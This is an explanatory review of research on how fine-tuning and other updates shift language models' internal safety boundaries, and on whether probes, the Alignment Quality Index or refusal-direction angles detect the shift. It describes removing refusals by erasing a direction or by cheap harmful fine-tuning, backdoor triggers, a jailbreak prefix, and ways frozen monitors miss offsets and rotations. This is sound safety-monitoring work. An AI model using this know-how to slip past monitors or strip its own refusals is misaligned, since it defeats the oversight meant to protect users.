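# Do a model's latent safety boundaries move when it is updated, and can light monitoring detect it?

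## What a latent safety boundary is and how an update could move it

A latent safety boundary is a surface in a language model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It forms during training, and researchers locate it afterwards by recording that activity while the model processes both kinds of request. Refusals depend on this boundary, because a chat model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent must somehow distinguish that request from a question about pesticides. A growing number of monitoring systems also depend on it, reading the difference directly from the internal activity without waiting for the model's answer.

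Developers often change deployed models. They fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, release new versions, or compress the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each of these updates changes the weights, the numbers that determine where the boundary lies, so the boundary may move.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation, or hidden state. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries, so it marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, much as two coordinates mark a point on a map. The model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, determine how each layer turns the previous layer's lists into new ones.

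Suppose a researcher runs a few hundred harmful and harmless requests through the model and records the activations at one layer. The requests form two clouds of points. Subtracting the average harmless point from the average harmful one gives an arrow from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other, and an arrow of this kind is what the field means by a direction. A linear probe turns the picture into a detector. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a coefficient, adds up the products and adds a constant:

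score = w · x + b

The probe flags the request when the score exceeds a threshold. The points whose score equals the threshold form a flat surface, which is the working estimate of the latent safety boundary. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that such a probe's score depends only on the part of x that lies along w. An activation can therefore move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score.

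Probes need little extra compute because they read activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect cyberattack requests about as well as a separate language model acting as judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a variant that scores every token as the model writes, so it can flag harm in the middle of an answer. Kramár and colleagues had trouble with inputs unlike those in the probe's training set, especially long ones. An update poses a different problem, because the requests stay the same but the model underneath the probe changes.

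### Thresholds and AUC

The operating point of a probe in service is its false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it flags) and its detection rate (the share of harmful requests it catches) at the threshold in use. Raising the threshold lowers both. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on how requests rank, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, but if the threshold stays fixed, that shift can make the false positive rate or the detection rate much worse.

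Tsatsos's data show how much the two can differ even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in a different test set, OR-Bench, whose toxic prompts received lower scores. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are not. So the boundary a probe finds partly separates alarming from unalarming language. Its position also depends on the prompts the researcher used, so comparing it before and after an update is of little use unless the prompts stay the same.

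### Refusal along a single direction

One reason to expect a boundary as simple as a flat surface is a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then tested the resulting direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. A single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions largely controlled refusal, which gave safety researchers something definite to compare before and after an update.

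Later work complicates this account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability, and reports distinct directions for them. But pushing activations along any of these directions produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the simple account still holds as an approximation.

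What the direction represents matters more for monitoring. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a direction for harmfulness that differs from the one for refusal. In a test described in a LessWrong post with the same title, the researchers gave the model a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at no. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

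### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known demonstration that harmless training data weakens refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after this training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade, which they call the harmfulness rate, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

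Dolly, another general instruction set, raised the harmfulness rate somewhat less than Alpaca did, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for the Llama model. LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs images with instructions, raised the Llama model's rate from 0% to 18.8%. Deliberate attacks have a much larger effect, and ten openly harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Later work on emergent misalignment found that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in areas the data didn't cover. Alpaca, however, was not chosen to do harm, and mixing 1,000 safety examples into it helped only partly, with GPT-3.5 Turbo still ending at 22.1%.

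Both models have long been superseded, and the exact percentages do not generalise well across studies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites studies that disagree on whether more passes over the data reduce safety further, and warns that automatic judges can grade the same text differently. The direction of the effect has been more consistent. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven data sets ranging from maths problems to openly harmful material, and every data set raised harmfulness.

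Qi and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so a higher harmfulness rate could mean that the boundary moved, that it blurred, or that it stayed in place but the model stopped acting on it.

### Why training that never mentions safety can reach the boundary

Fine-tuning searches for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the answers in the training data more probable. As Qi and colleagues write it, the procedure minimises

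−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where a is the desired answer, u the user's message and s the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Every term in this sum, the loss, comes from the training data. If the data contain no harmful requests, no term grows when the model stops refusing them, and none grows when harmful and harmless activations slide together. Nothing in the arithmetic holds the boundary in place.

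A model has no separate weights for safety. The same matrices process a request for a recipe and a request for a weapon, so an update that improves the response to the recipe request changes the activations for both requests.

An update for an unrelated task can damage safety even if only a few directions in weight space matter for it. A random update would mostly miss those directions. Springer and colleagues estimate that when d of the n dimensions of weight space are sensitive, about d/n of a random update's squared length lies in them, which is a tiny share for a model with billions of weights. But training follows the slope of the loss, and the direction of that slope changes as the weights change. Even if the first step avoids the sensitive region, later steps can curve into it, so that the displacement there grows with the square of training time, t². The damage to safety grows with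 the square of the displacement, and therefore with t⁴. Under that law, doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16, and what looks like a sudden collapse is a smooth curve that starts out very flat.

The theorem is a lower bound for the early part of training. It assumes both a model perfectly tuned for safety beforehand and the curvature that does the steering. The experiments partly support it. With full fine-tuning, a score for the overlap between an update and the sensitive region mostly separated the damaging data sets from the mild ones, but with LoRA that relation was no longer clear. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises competing explanations: safety training may shape little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, the model may return towards its state before safety training, or the fine-tuning data may resemble the safety data closely enough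 to override it. Several of these could be true at once.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it learns two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. At rank 8 they hold 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. This restricts how a layer can change, but the addition still acts on every request, including harmful ones. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, and in its basic form uses no training data. The rounding errors slightly disturb the activations at every layer, and how much that matters depends on how coarse the rounding is. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites experiments in which 2-bit storage made models more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit storage did.

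### Four outcomes in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example is enough to show what an update can do. Harmless requests are normally distributed around (0,0) and harmful requests around (4,0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe flags any request whose first coordinate is above 2.33, which includes 1% of harmless requests and about 95% of harmful ones.

The AUC follows from a formula that Tsatsos derives for bell-shaped clouds of equal spread. Write d′ for the distance between the centres, in standard deviations. The gap between a random harmful score and a random harmless score then averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so

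AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d′ = 4 this gives 0.998.

**Offset.** Suppose an update adds 1 to the first coordinate of every activation. Both clouds move together, so the ranking of requests does not change and the AUC stays at 0.998. But the harmless cloud is now closer to the threshold, and false positives rise from 1% to about 9%. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, that means some 92,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. An equal offset in the opposite direction almost eliminates false positives, but it does more harm because detection falls from 95% to 75%. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the offset fixes either case, and an operator needs only harmless requests to find the new value. Activations shift in real models too. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning moved the average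 activations of a small Qwen model away from those of its base on benchmark questions, though the paper did not measure harmfulness there.

**Rotation.** The harmless cloud stays at (0,0) and the harmful cloud rotates 60 degrees around it, to (2, 3.46). The clouds are still 4 apart, but a frozen probe, one fitted before the update and left unchanged, still uses only the first coordinate, where the distance has shrunk to 4 cos 60° = 2. Its AUC falls to about 0.92 and its detection rate to about 37%, while its false positive rate stays at 1%. A new probe fitted to the rotated clouds restores the original performance, but fitting it requires labelled examples of both harmful and harmless requests.

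Sixty degrees is large compared with the rotations measured so far. Tsatsos compared four base models with two successors each, a chat version and a version trained on a stronger model's written-out reasoning, and found rotations of 17 to 35 degrees. On XSTest, the AUC of the frozen probes changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A stable AUC does not prove that a fixed threshold still works, because in the two-dimensional example a rotation of 35 degrees would lower the AUC only to 0.99 but detection to 83%. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts. Part of the rotation was probably along directions that the probes do not read.

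**Loss of separation.** If the harmful cloud drifts inwards until its centre lies at (1,0), the best possible AUC falls to about 0.76. Refitting the probe cannot raise it further, because some of the information that distinguished the two classes is gone. At the old threshold, the probe catches 9% of harmful requests. Lowering the threshold until it catches 95% again would flag about three quarters of the harmless ones.

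Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found both recoverable drift and real loss in small models, using probes that read facts about a text instead of harmfulness. During continued training, frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The facts were still encoded, since a linear remapping with an offset, which needed no labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the drift, so real changes may not fit a single category. A different training objective, which pulled activations towards simplified reconstructions of themselves, caused a loss that no remapping could undo. Newly fitted probes lost accuracy too, and the loss was not visible in how well the model predicted text.

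**Loss of link to output.** The clouds stay at (0,0) and (4,0) and the probe's measurements don't change, but the model starts answering harmful requests. This can happen because the model represents harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal representation of harmfulness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refusal signal survived fine-tuning on harmless data. A monitor that reads activations still works in such a model and may be the only safeguard left.

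### Which measurement detects which outcome

| Outcome | AUC, frozen probe | False positives / detection, frozen probe | AUC, refitted probe | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.998 | 1% / 95% | 0.998 | Intact |
| Offset of +1 | 0.998 | 9% / over 99% | 0.998 | Either way |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.92 | 1% / 37% | 0.998 | Either way |
| Distance shrinks from 4 to 1 | 0.76 | 1% / 9% | 0.76 | Either way |
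| Loss of link to output | 0.998 | 1% / 95% | 0.998 | Stop |

"Either way" appears in the last column because the example specifies the geometry at one layer but not what later layers do with it. A model may keep refusing for some time after its clouds of safe and unsafe activations have begun to merge. The Alignment Quality Index, which scores how well the two are separated, is an attempt to detect this.

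The AUC of a frozen probe does not detect the offset or the lost link. Checking the operating point on labelled requests also reveals the offset, but it does not distinguish a rotation from a loss of separation, because detection collapses in both cases. Fitting a new probe does distinguish them. Only the model's answers reveal the lost link, usually through the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. This is also the slowest test, because the model has to write its replies and a person or another model has to judge them.

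The lightest check is to track the share of live traffic the probe flags, which needs no labels and no extra model runs. In the example, it would detect an offset in either direction but hardly anything else. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the rotation that cuts detection from 95% to 37% moves the overall flag rate only from 1.08% to 1.03%, which ordinary variation in traffic would easily hide.

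## A separation score that fell while the outputs looked unchanged

A monitor has to measure the distance between harmful and harmless activations to detect them moving closer together. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) proposed the Alignment Quality Index (AQI) in *Beyond Refusals* as a lightweight way to do this. They warned that "latent alignment boundaries may shift" when developers update a model, instruction-tune it or expose it to new data.

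In their central test, Borah and colleagues trained a chat model further on ordinary conversations. Automatic graders gave its answers almost the same marks as before, but the index fell by a fifth. They interpret the fall as an early sign that the safety boundary was collapsing. If they are right, a developer could catch a damaging update before any answer got worse. Their formulas and numbers support the weaker conclusion that something in the activations changed, and it may not have been the boundary.

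### From activations to a single score

The difference between harmful and harmless texts may be clearer in some of a model's layers than in others, so the index uses a weighted average of all of them. For a prompt x with an answer y, the pooled embedding is

h̃(x, y) = Σₗ α⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁾(x, y)

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state at layer l. The weights α⁽ˡ⁾ are non-negative and add up to 1. To find them, Borah and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the weights, on pairs of one safe and one unsafe text. The loss for each pair is max(0, M − distance), which pushes the two embeddings apart until they are at least a margin M from each other. In a 30-layer example, layers 11 to 24 carry about 60% of the weight and the first five layers less than 4%.

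Two standard formulas from cluster analysis then measure how well the safe and unsafe embeddings separate. Suppose there are n₁ safe and n₂ unsafe texts, n in total. Write D for the distance between the centres of the two clusters, and W for the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its own cluster. The Xie–Beni index is

XBI = W / (n D²)

This is the average squared spread within the clusters, divided by the squared distance between them, so a low value means tight clusters that lie far apart. The Calinski–Harabasz index runs in the opposite direction:

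CHI = (B / W)(n − 2)

Here B is the scatter between clusters. Each cluster contributes its number of points times the squared distance from its centre to the mean of all points. The AQI is a weighted sum of the two, with the Xie–Beni index inverted so that higher always means better separated:

AQI = λ / XBI + (1 − λ) CHI

The default value of λ is 0.5.

### Two indices that measure one quantity

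Borah and colleagues combine the two indices because they expect them to catch different failures. In their account, CHI might stay high while the unsafe cluster loosens, and only XBI would then detect the change. With two labelled clusters this cannot happen. The mean of all points lies on the line between the two centres, which makes B equal to (n₁n₂/n)D². Substituting that into the second formula gives

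CHI = (n₁n₂/n²)(n − 2) × 1/XBI

CHI equals 1/XBI times a factor that is constant for a fixed set of prompts, so any update changes both by the same percentage. The composite is therefore just D²/W multiplied by a number that depends on the sample size. With 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts, CHI is 249.5 times 1/XBI and makes up 99.6% of the default sum. Changing λ rescales the score but cannot change the percentage by which it falls. Doubling the number of prompts roughly doubles the score even if the geometry stays the same.

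In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the centres are 4 apart and the standard deviation is 1. With 500 requests in each cloud, the average squared distance from a point to its centre is 1 + 1 = 2, and D² is 16. XBI is then 2/16 = 0.125, CHI is 249.5 × 8 = 1,996, and the AQI is 1,002.

| Change to the clouds | XBI | CHI | AQI | AUC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 1,996 | 1,002 | 0.998 |
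| Offset of +1 | 0.125 | 1,996 | 1,002 | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.125 | 1,996 | 1,002 | 0.998 |
| Distance shrinks from 4 to 3 | 0.222 | 1,123 | 564 | 0.983 |
| Spread in the second coordinate grows from 1 to 1.6 | 0.223 | 1,121 | 563 | 0.998 |

The offset and the rotation both made a frozen probe much less reliable, but neither changes the AQI. An operator using a probe would need another check to detect them.

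The last two rows are a problem for the index's main purpose. Both show a fall of 44%, but the classes become harder to tell apart only in the first. In the second, the clouds stretch parallel to the boundary, and a linear probe works as well as before. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and W adds up the spread in all of them, including the many unrelated to harm. Fine-tuning that makes a model represent topics or writing styles more distinctly could therefore lower the score without affecting safety. The score is invariant only under shifts, rotations and uniform scaling, although Borah and colleagues list invariance under affine transformations among the index's strengths. Stretching one axis is also an affine transformation, and it changes the score.

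### Exam questions against harmful requests

The prompts come from LITMUS, a set that Borah and colleagues compiled to detect damage from fine-tuning. It contains 10,000 one-line prompts, half safe and half unsafe. The safe half comes from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The unsafe half comes from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, a set of OpenAI moderation prompts, and HateCheck, a test for hate-speech detectors. A typical safe prompt asks which planet is known as the Red Planet, and a typical unsafe one asks how to launder money without detection.

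These halves differ in much more than harm. One consists largely of short factual questions, and the other of requests for instructions or abuse. Their activations would probably form separate clusters even in a model that represented only topic and style, and training that model on conversations could easily shift the clusters relative to each other. Borah and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "spurious clusters driven by lexical or topical biases" and report that the genre of the prompts alone can move the score by up to 0.12. When they tested one model on adversarial prompts instead of the usual ones, its AQI dropped from 0.85 to 0.40 with no change to the weights.

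A better-matched design would compare texts that differ only in whether they are harmful. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal) comes closer to this by testing whether a model's internal representations stay consistent when harmful and safe statements are inverted.

The paper also describes the sources of LITMUS inconsistently. Its sample list attributes "Write a haiku about winter" to MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions. An appendix describes LITMUS differently, as 500 safe, 500 unsafe and 500 disguised unsafe texts from partly different sources.

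### The ShareGPT test

Borah and colleagues first trained Llama-2-Chat 7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The pairs came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. ShareGPT contains no deliberate attacks, but it also contains no examples that teach the model to refuse.

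They graded the answers in two ways. For G-Eval, GPT-4 scored them against a rubric for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For the judge score, another model compared answers with each other. In a separate test, they left the DPO model unchanged and varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

| Model and setting | G-Eval | Judge score | AQI |
|---|---|---|---|
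| Before ShareGPT | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| After ShareGPT | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DPO model, temperature 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| DPO model, temperature 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| DPO model, temperature 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The temperature results show that the index is repeatable, which is useful for comparing checkpoints. Activations on a prompt do not depend on temperature, so the small decline from 0.84 to 0.81 is probably because the embeddings include the sampled answers. But repeatability doesn't establish that the index measures safety. At temperature 1.0, users receive the answers that scored 0.42, and the AQI barely reflects that these are worse.

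The G-Eval score of 0.83 before ShareGPT fine-tuning matches the low-temperature reading, which suggests that Borah and colleagues compared the two checkpoints with little sampling randomness. They didn't report whether the fine-tuned model does worse than the original at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, where weakened refusals might show up more often.

### Was the fall an early warning?

The fall in the AQI was an early warning only if the answers later got worse. The test has only two checkpoints, and Borah and colleagues did not continue the training to see whether that happened. Another of their models, a Llama-2-Chat model fine-tuned on ShareGPT together with OpenOrca, a large instruction set, scored 0.65 on the AQI, 0.60 on G-Eval and 0.62 with the judge. Those scores would fit a pattern in which the AQI falls first and the other two follow. But this model had a different training history,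 so it can't serve as a third checkpoint.

The paper's validation of the AQI is also in tension with its ShareGPT result. Across four test conditions, the AQI stayed within 0.05 of both output grades, and the paper presents this agreement as evidence that the AQI measures alignment. In the ShareGPT test, the AQI and the grades disagree, and the paper concludes that the grades missed something. That could be true, because G-Eval mixes harmlessness with helpfulness and honesty, so a model could refuse less often and still keep its overall grade. Settling it would take a third measurement, such as the attack success rate on harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

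In a further experiment, Borah and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on noisy data with hidden triggers, and this time they measured attacks. The AQI fell by 72.5% in a model with 1.1 billion parameters, where the triggers succeeded 90.3% of the time, and by 20.2% in one with 65 billion, where they succeeded 42.5% of the time. Across the six models in between, both figures also decreased as model size increased. This pattern would be expected if the index tracks damage, although smaller models may simply do worse on both measures. The results also don't show whether the AQI fell before or after the triggers began to work.

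*Q-realign* (2026), from a different group, reports that benign and malicious activations were markedly less separable across layers after fine-tuning, using its own measure of separation. Harmful outputs rose sharply at the same time, so this result independently supports the idea that fine-tuning can reduce separation, but not that separation falls before behaviour changes.

### What the number 0.17 could mean

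The formula for the AQI gives values in the hundreds or thousands for a sample of this size, while the reported scores lie between 0 and 1. Borah and colleagues state that they normalised them but do not explain how. Their appendix contains a second definition, a geometric mean:

AQI = (CHI / CHI_max)^λ × exp(−XBI)^(1−λ)

CHI_max is a high reference value, the 99th percentile in a pool of other outputs. The geometric mean version fits the published numbers better. Borah and colleagues list CHI, XBI and the AQI for four batch sizes from 16 to 128, and the geometric mean reproduces all four AQI values when CHI_max is about 38.7.

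However, the CHI and XBI values in that list do not match the definitions of the two indices. For classes of equal size, their product should be (n − 2)/4, which rises from 3.5 for 16 texts to 31.5 for 128. The published products fall from 2.1 to 1.8, so at least one index must come from a different formula from the one in the main text.

This makes the drop from 0.85 to 0.68 hard to interpret geometrically. The distance between the clusters shrank relative to their spread by about 11% if the scores are weighted sums divided by a constant, or by just under 20% if they are geometric means. Neither is a collapse. In the two-dimensional example, bringing the clouds 20% closer lowers the best possible AUC only from 0.998 to 0.988.

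Borah and colleagues define the before-and-after comparison on the same prompts, but they also don't specify whether they retrained the pooling weights after the update. If they did, part of the drop may come from the new fit. If they kept the old weights, averaging over layers can make a rotation look like a loss of separation, even when each layer still separates the classes as well as before. Suppose two layers have equal weight and the arrow from the harmless to the harmful centre has length 4 in both. When the arrows point the same way, their average also has length 4. If fine-tuning turns one of them by 60 degrees, the average shrinks to 3.46 and D² falls by a quarter. With the spread unchanged, that alone would lower the weighted-sum AQI by 25%, more than the fall in the ShareGPT test.

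An appendix describes another pooling method, which needs no training and weights each layer by its similarity to a reference vector for safe text. With this method, even a simple offset could change the weights and therefore the score.

The drop of 0.17 is well above the standard deviations that Borah and colleagues report for the index elsewhere, which were 0.02 when they varied the temperature or paraphrased the prompts and 0.06 when they added adversarial suffixes. It is also larger than the 0.11 change in score between batches of 16 and 128 texts, so these kinds of noise are unlikely to explain it. But none of these figures measures how much the score varies from one fine-tuning run to the next, and the ShareGPT result has no error bar. The version published in November 2025 has the same numbers and still provides neither a measure of variation between runs nor an error bar. No independent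 group appears to have repeated the test.

A stronger version of the experiment would take few resources. It would keep the prompts, batch size and pooling weights fixed, report D² and W separately, and repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds. It would also fit a new probe to each checkpoint to test whether the classes had really become harder to separate.

### Stated limits and later work

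Borah and colleagues describe the index as a complement to tests of behaviour and list eight limits. Besides the problem of topic and wording, they note that a binary label cannot capture degrees of harm, that one outlier can distort a cluster's centre, and that scores from different model families are not comparable. The index does not identify what caused a drop, and sophisticated jailbreaks may evade it. They have applied it mainly to text models. The last limit is the memory and time it needs, though they report processing 256 texts in under two seconds on a single A100 graphics processor. That makes it light enough for routine use, at least when the model does not have to write new answers.

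One of their results makes it harder to treat the AQI as a simple measure of alignment. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make models safer and more helpful, but after RLHF the AQI was lower than in the base models on all seven categories of human values they examined, by between 0.01 and 0.11. By contrast, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that, on a different measure, several kinds of alignment training increased the separation between safe and harmful prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

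That work uses the Bhattacharyya distance, which for bell-shaped clouds accounts for the spread in each direction. In the two-dimensional example, it starts at 2 and falls to 1.125 when the clouds move closer, but stays at 2 when they stretch along the boundary. It therefore avoids the false alarm in the last row of the table, but offsets and rotations also leave it unchanged.

The LITMUS prompts, or something very close to them, soon reappeared under another name. In August 2025, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, introduced DriftCheck, whose description matches that of LITMUS almost word for word, including the size, sources and sample prompts. They used it to test AlignGuard-LoRA, a form of LoRA meant to protect safety during fine-tuning. The method estimates which directions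 in weight space most affect the training loss, treats them as critical to alignment, and penalises the part of an update that lies along them. Further penalties stabilise the rest of the update and keep the two parts from overlapping. These directions are not guaranteed to matter for safety, because the loss is that of the new task. Das and colleagues support the choice with an experiment in which even small changes along them markedly reduced refusals. They also report up to 50% less drift than with ordinary fine-tuning.

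DriftCheck counted refusals and toxic answers instead of asking for an overall grade. By that count, both standard LoRA and full fine-tuning substantially damaged a safety-trained Llama 3. The model and training data differ from those in the ShareGPT test, but the prompts are nearly the same, so the flat grades in the ShareGPT test may reflect what the graders measured more than how the model behaved.

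## Refusal and other alignment directions during instruction tuning

A rotation leaves the AQI unchanged, so a developer who suspects one needs a different measurement. The obvious method is to find the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests before and after the update, then compute the angle between the two directions. This takes a few hundred forward passes and doesn't require the model to generate answers, so it needs about as little compute as the AQI.

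Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, applied this method to three chat models during instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good answers. They found that the direction turned in all three and argue that this is one reason the models refused less afterwards. The first finding is solid, but the causal claim is harder to establish because a direction can turn without causing harm.

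### How far the direction turned

Du and colleagues extracted the refusal direction r at every layer with the difference-of-averages method of Arditi and colleagues, using the activation at the last token of each instruction. They repeated this at several checkpoints and compared each new direction with the original by cosine similarity:

cos θ = (r_before · r_after) / (‖r_before‖ ‖r_after‖)

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not turned, 0.87 means it has turned 30 degrees, and 0 means it has turned 90 degrees. The cosine does not depend on the length of r, so it cannot show whether the two classes have moved closer together.

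Du and colleagues used LoRA to train the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten passes over a mixed dataset. It contained 6,659 reasoning problems, each with a worked solution, and 10,000 conversations from Alpaca, the instruction set that had weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

The direction kept moving away from its starting point throughout training, but the largest shift came in the first pass. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong near the output. Du and colleagues plot the cosines for each layer but don't give their values. For comparison, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports average cosines at one middle layer of 0.89 for Llama-3-8B and 0.74 for Mistral-7B (turns of about 27 and 43 degrees) after training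 on three ordinary tasks in a row.

The large early shift does not necessarily contradict the theorem of Springer and colleagues, under which damage grows very slowly at first. The first measurement came after 16,659 examples, and any slow phase may have ended by then.

Du and colleagues tested safety with two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. They separately counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained any of a list of harmless stock phrases. The table also includes two versions of a constraint they designed to limit the drift.

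| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | None | 1.20 | 6.1% | 41.6% |
| | Ordinary tuning | 3.33 | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| | Light constraint throughout | 2.06 | 28.8% | 66.2% |
| | Strong constraint early on | 1.39 | 20.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | None | 1.16 | 5.7% | 73.6% |
| | Ordinary tuning | 3.73 | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| | Light constraint throughout | 3.16 | 62.7% | 76.4% |
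| | Strong constraint early on | 2.36 | 37.9% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | None | 1.96 | 18.9% | 63.4% |
| | Ordinary tuning | 3.58 | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| | Light constraint throughout | 2.42 | 36.3% | 74.8% |
| | Strong constraint early on | 2.16 | 33.5% | 75.6% |

Most of the damage from ordinary tuning appeared under jailbreaks. On plain harmful requests, Llama-2's harmfulness score rose from about 1 to 2.02 on one set and 1.74 on the other. With an added instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely! Here's", the score rose from 1.05 to 4.49. Testing only plain requests would have missed much of the change.

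### Constraining the drift as a causal test

If the drift helps to cause the loss of refusals, preventing it should preserve them. Du and colleagues tested this with a method they call ProCon, for projection constraint. At each layer they project the activation x of every answer token onto the original refusal direction, which gives a single number, z = r · x. They record z before training begins and then penalise any departure from it:

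loss = task loss + α × Σ |z_now − z_start|

The sum runs over all layers and all answer tokens in the training data. The constraint is light when α is 0.1 or 0.2 and strong when α is 1 or 2.

The light constraint prevented 59% of the rise in attack success for Llama-2 and 65% for Qwen2, but only 13% for Llama-3. A strong constraint throughout training preserved refusals better but somewhat reduced task performance, so Du and colleagues also tried applying it only in an initial warm-up phase, followed by the usual ten unconstrained passes. This prevented 51% to 74% of the rise. The protection continued after the constraint was removed, which fits the finding that the direction moves most at the start. The warm-up took about four passes for the Llama models and about sixteen for Qwen2.

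Task accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of ordinary tuning in five of the six constrained runs and was 0.6 points higher in the other. The constraint therefore did not preserve refusals simply by stopping the models from learning. Du and colleagues extracted the direction again after constrained training and found that it had turned less in all three models, especially in the deeper layers.

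These results make it likely that movement relative to the refusal direction contributes to the damage, but they do not show that the rotation itself does. The penalty directly restricts offsets along the old direction, and in the main experiment it does so only for harmless training texts. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, moving the harmful cloud from (4,0) to (4,3) turns the direction by 37 degrees but leaves every coordinate along the old direction unchanged, so the penalty would be zero. The penalty therefore reduced the rotation indirectly, and the offset it suppressed may have caused the damage.

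Du and colleagues do not report a control run with the same penalty applied along a random direction, which would test whether any restriction on the activations protects refusals. They do report that constraining only the last layer worked less well than constraining all layers, with an attack success rate for Llama-2 of 48.3% instead of 28.8%, but that comparison also changes how much of the model the penalty restricts.

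SWAT, an earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers, shifts more of the learning onto parts of the model that can change with little damage to safety. It does not use the refusal direction. On Llama-3 it held attack success to 31.4%, lower than either version of ProCon in the table. Nobody has reported how far the refusal direction rotated under SWAT. If it rotated as much as in ordinary tuning, that would be strong evidence against rotation as the main cause of the safety loss.

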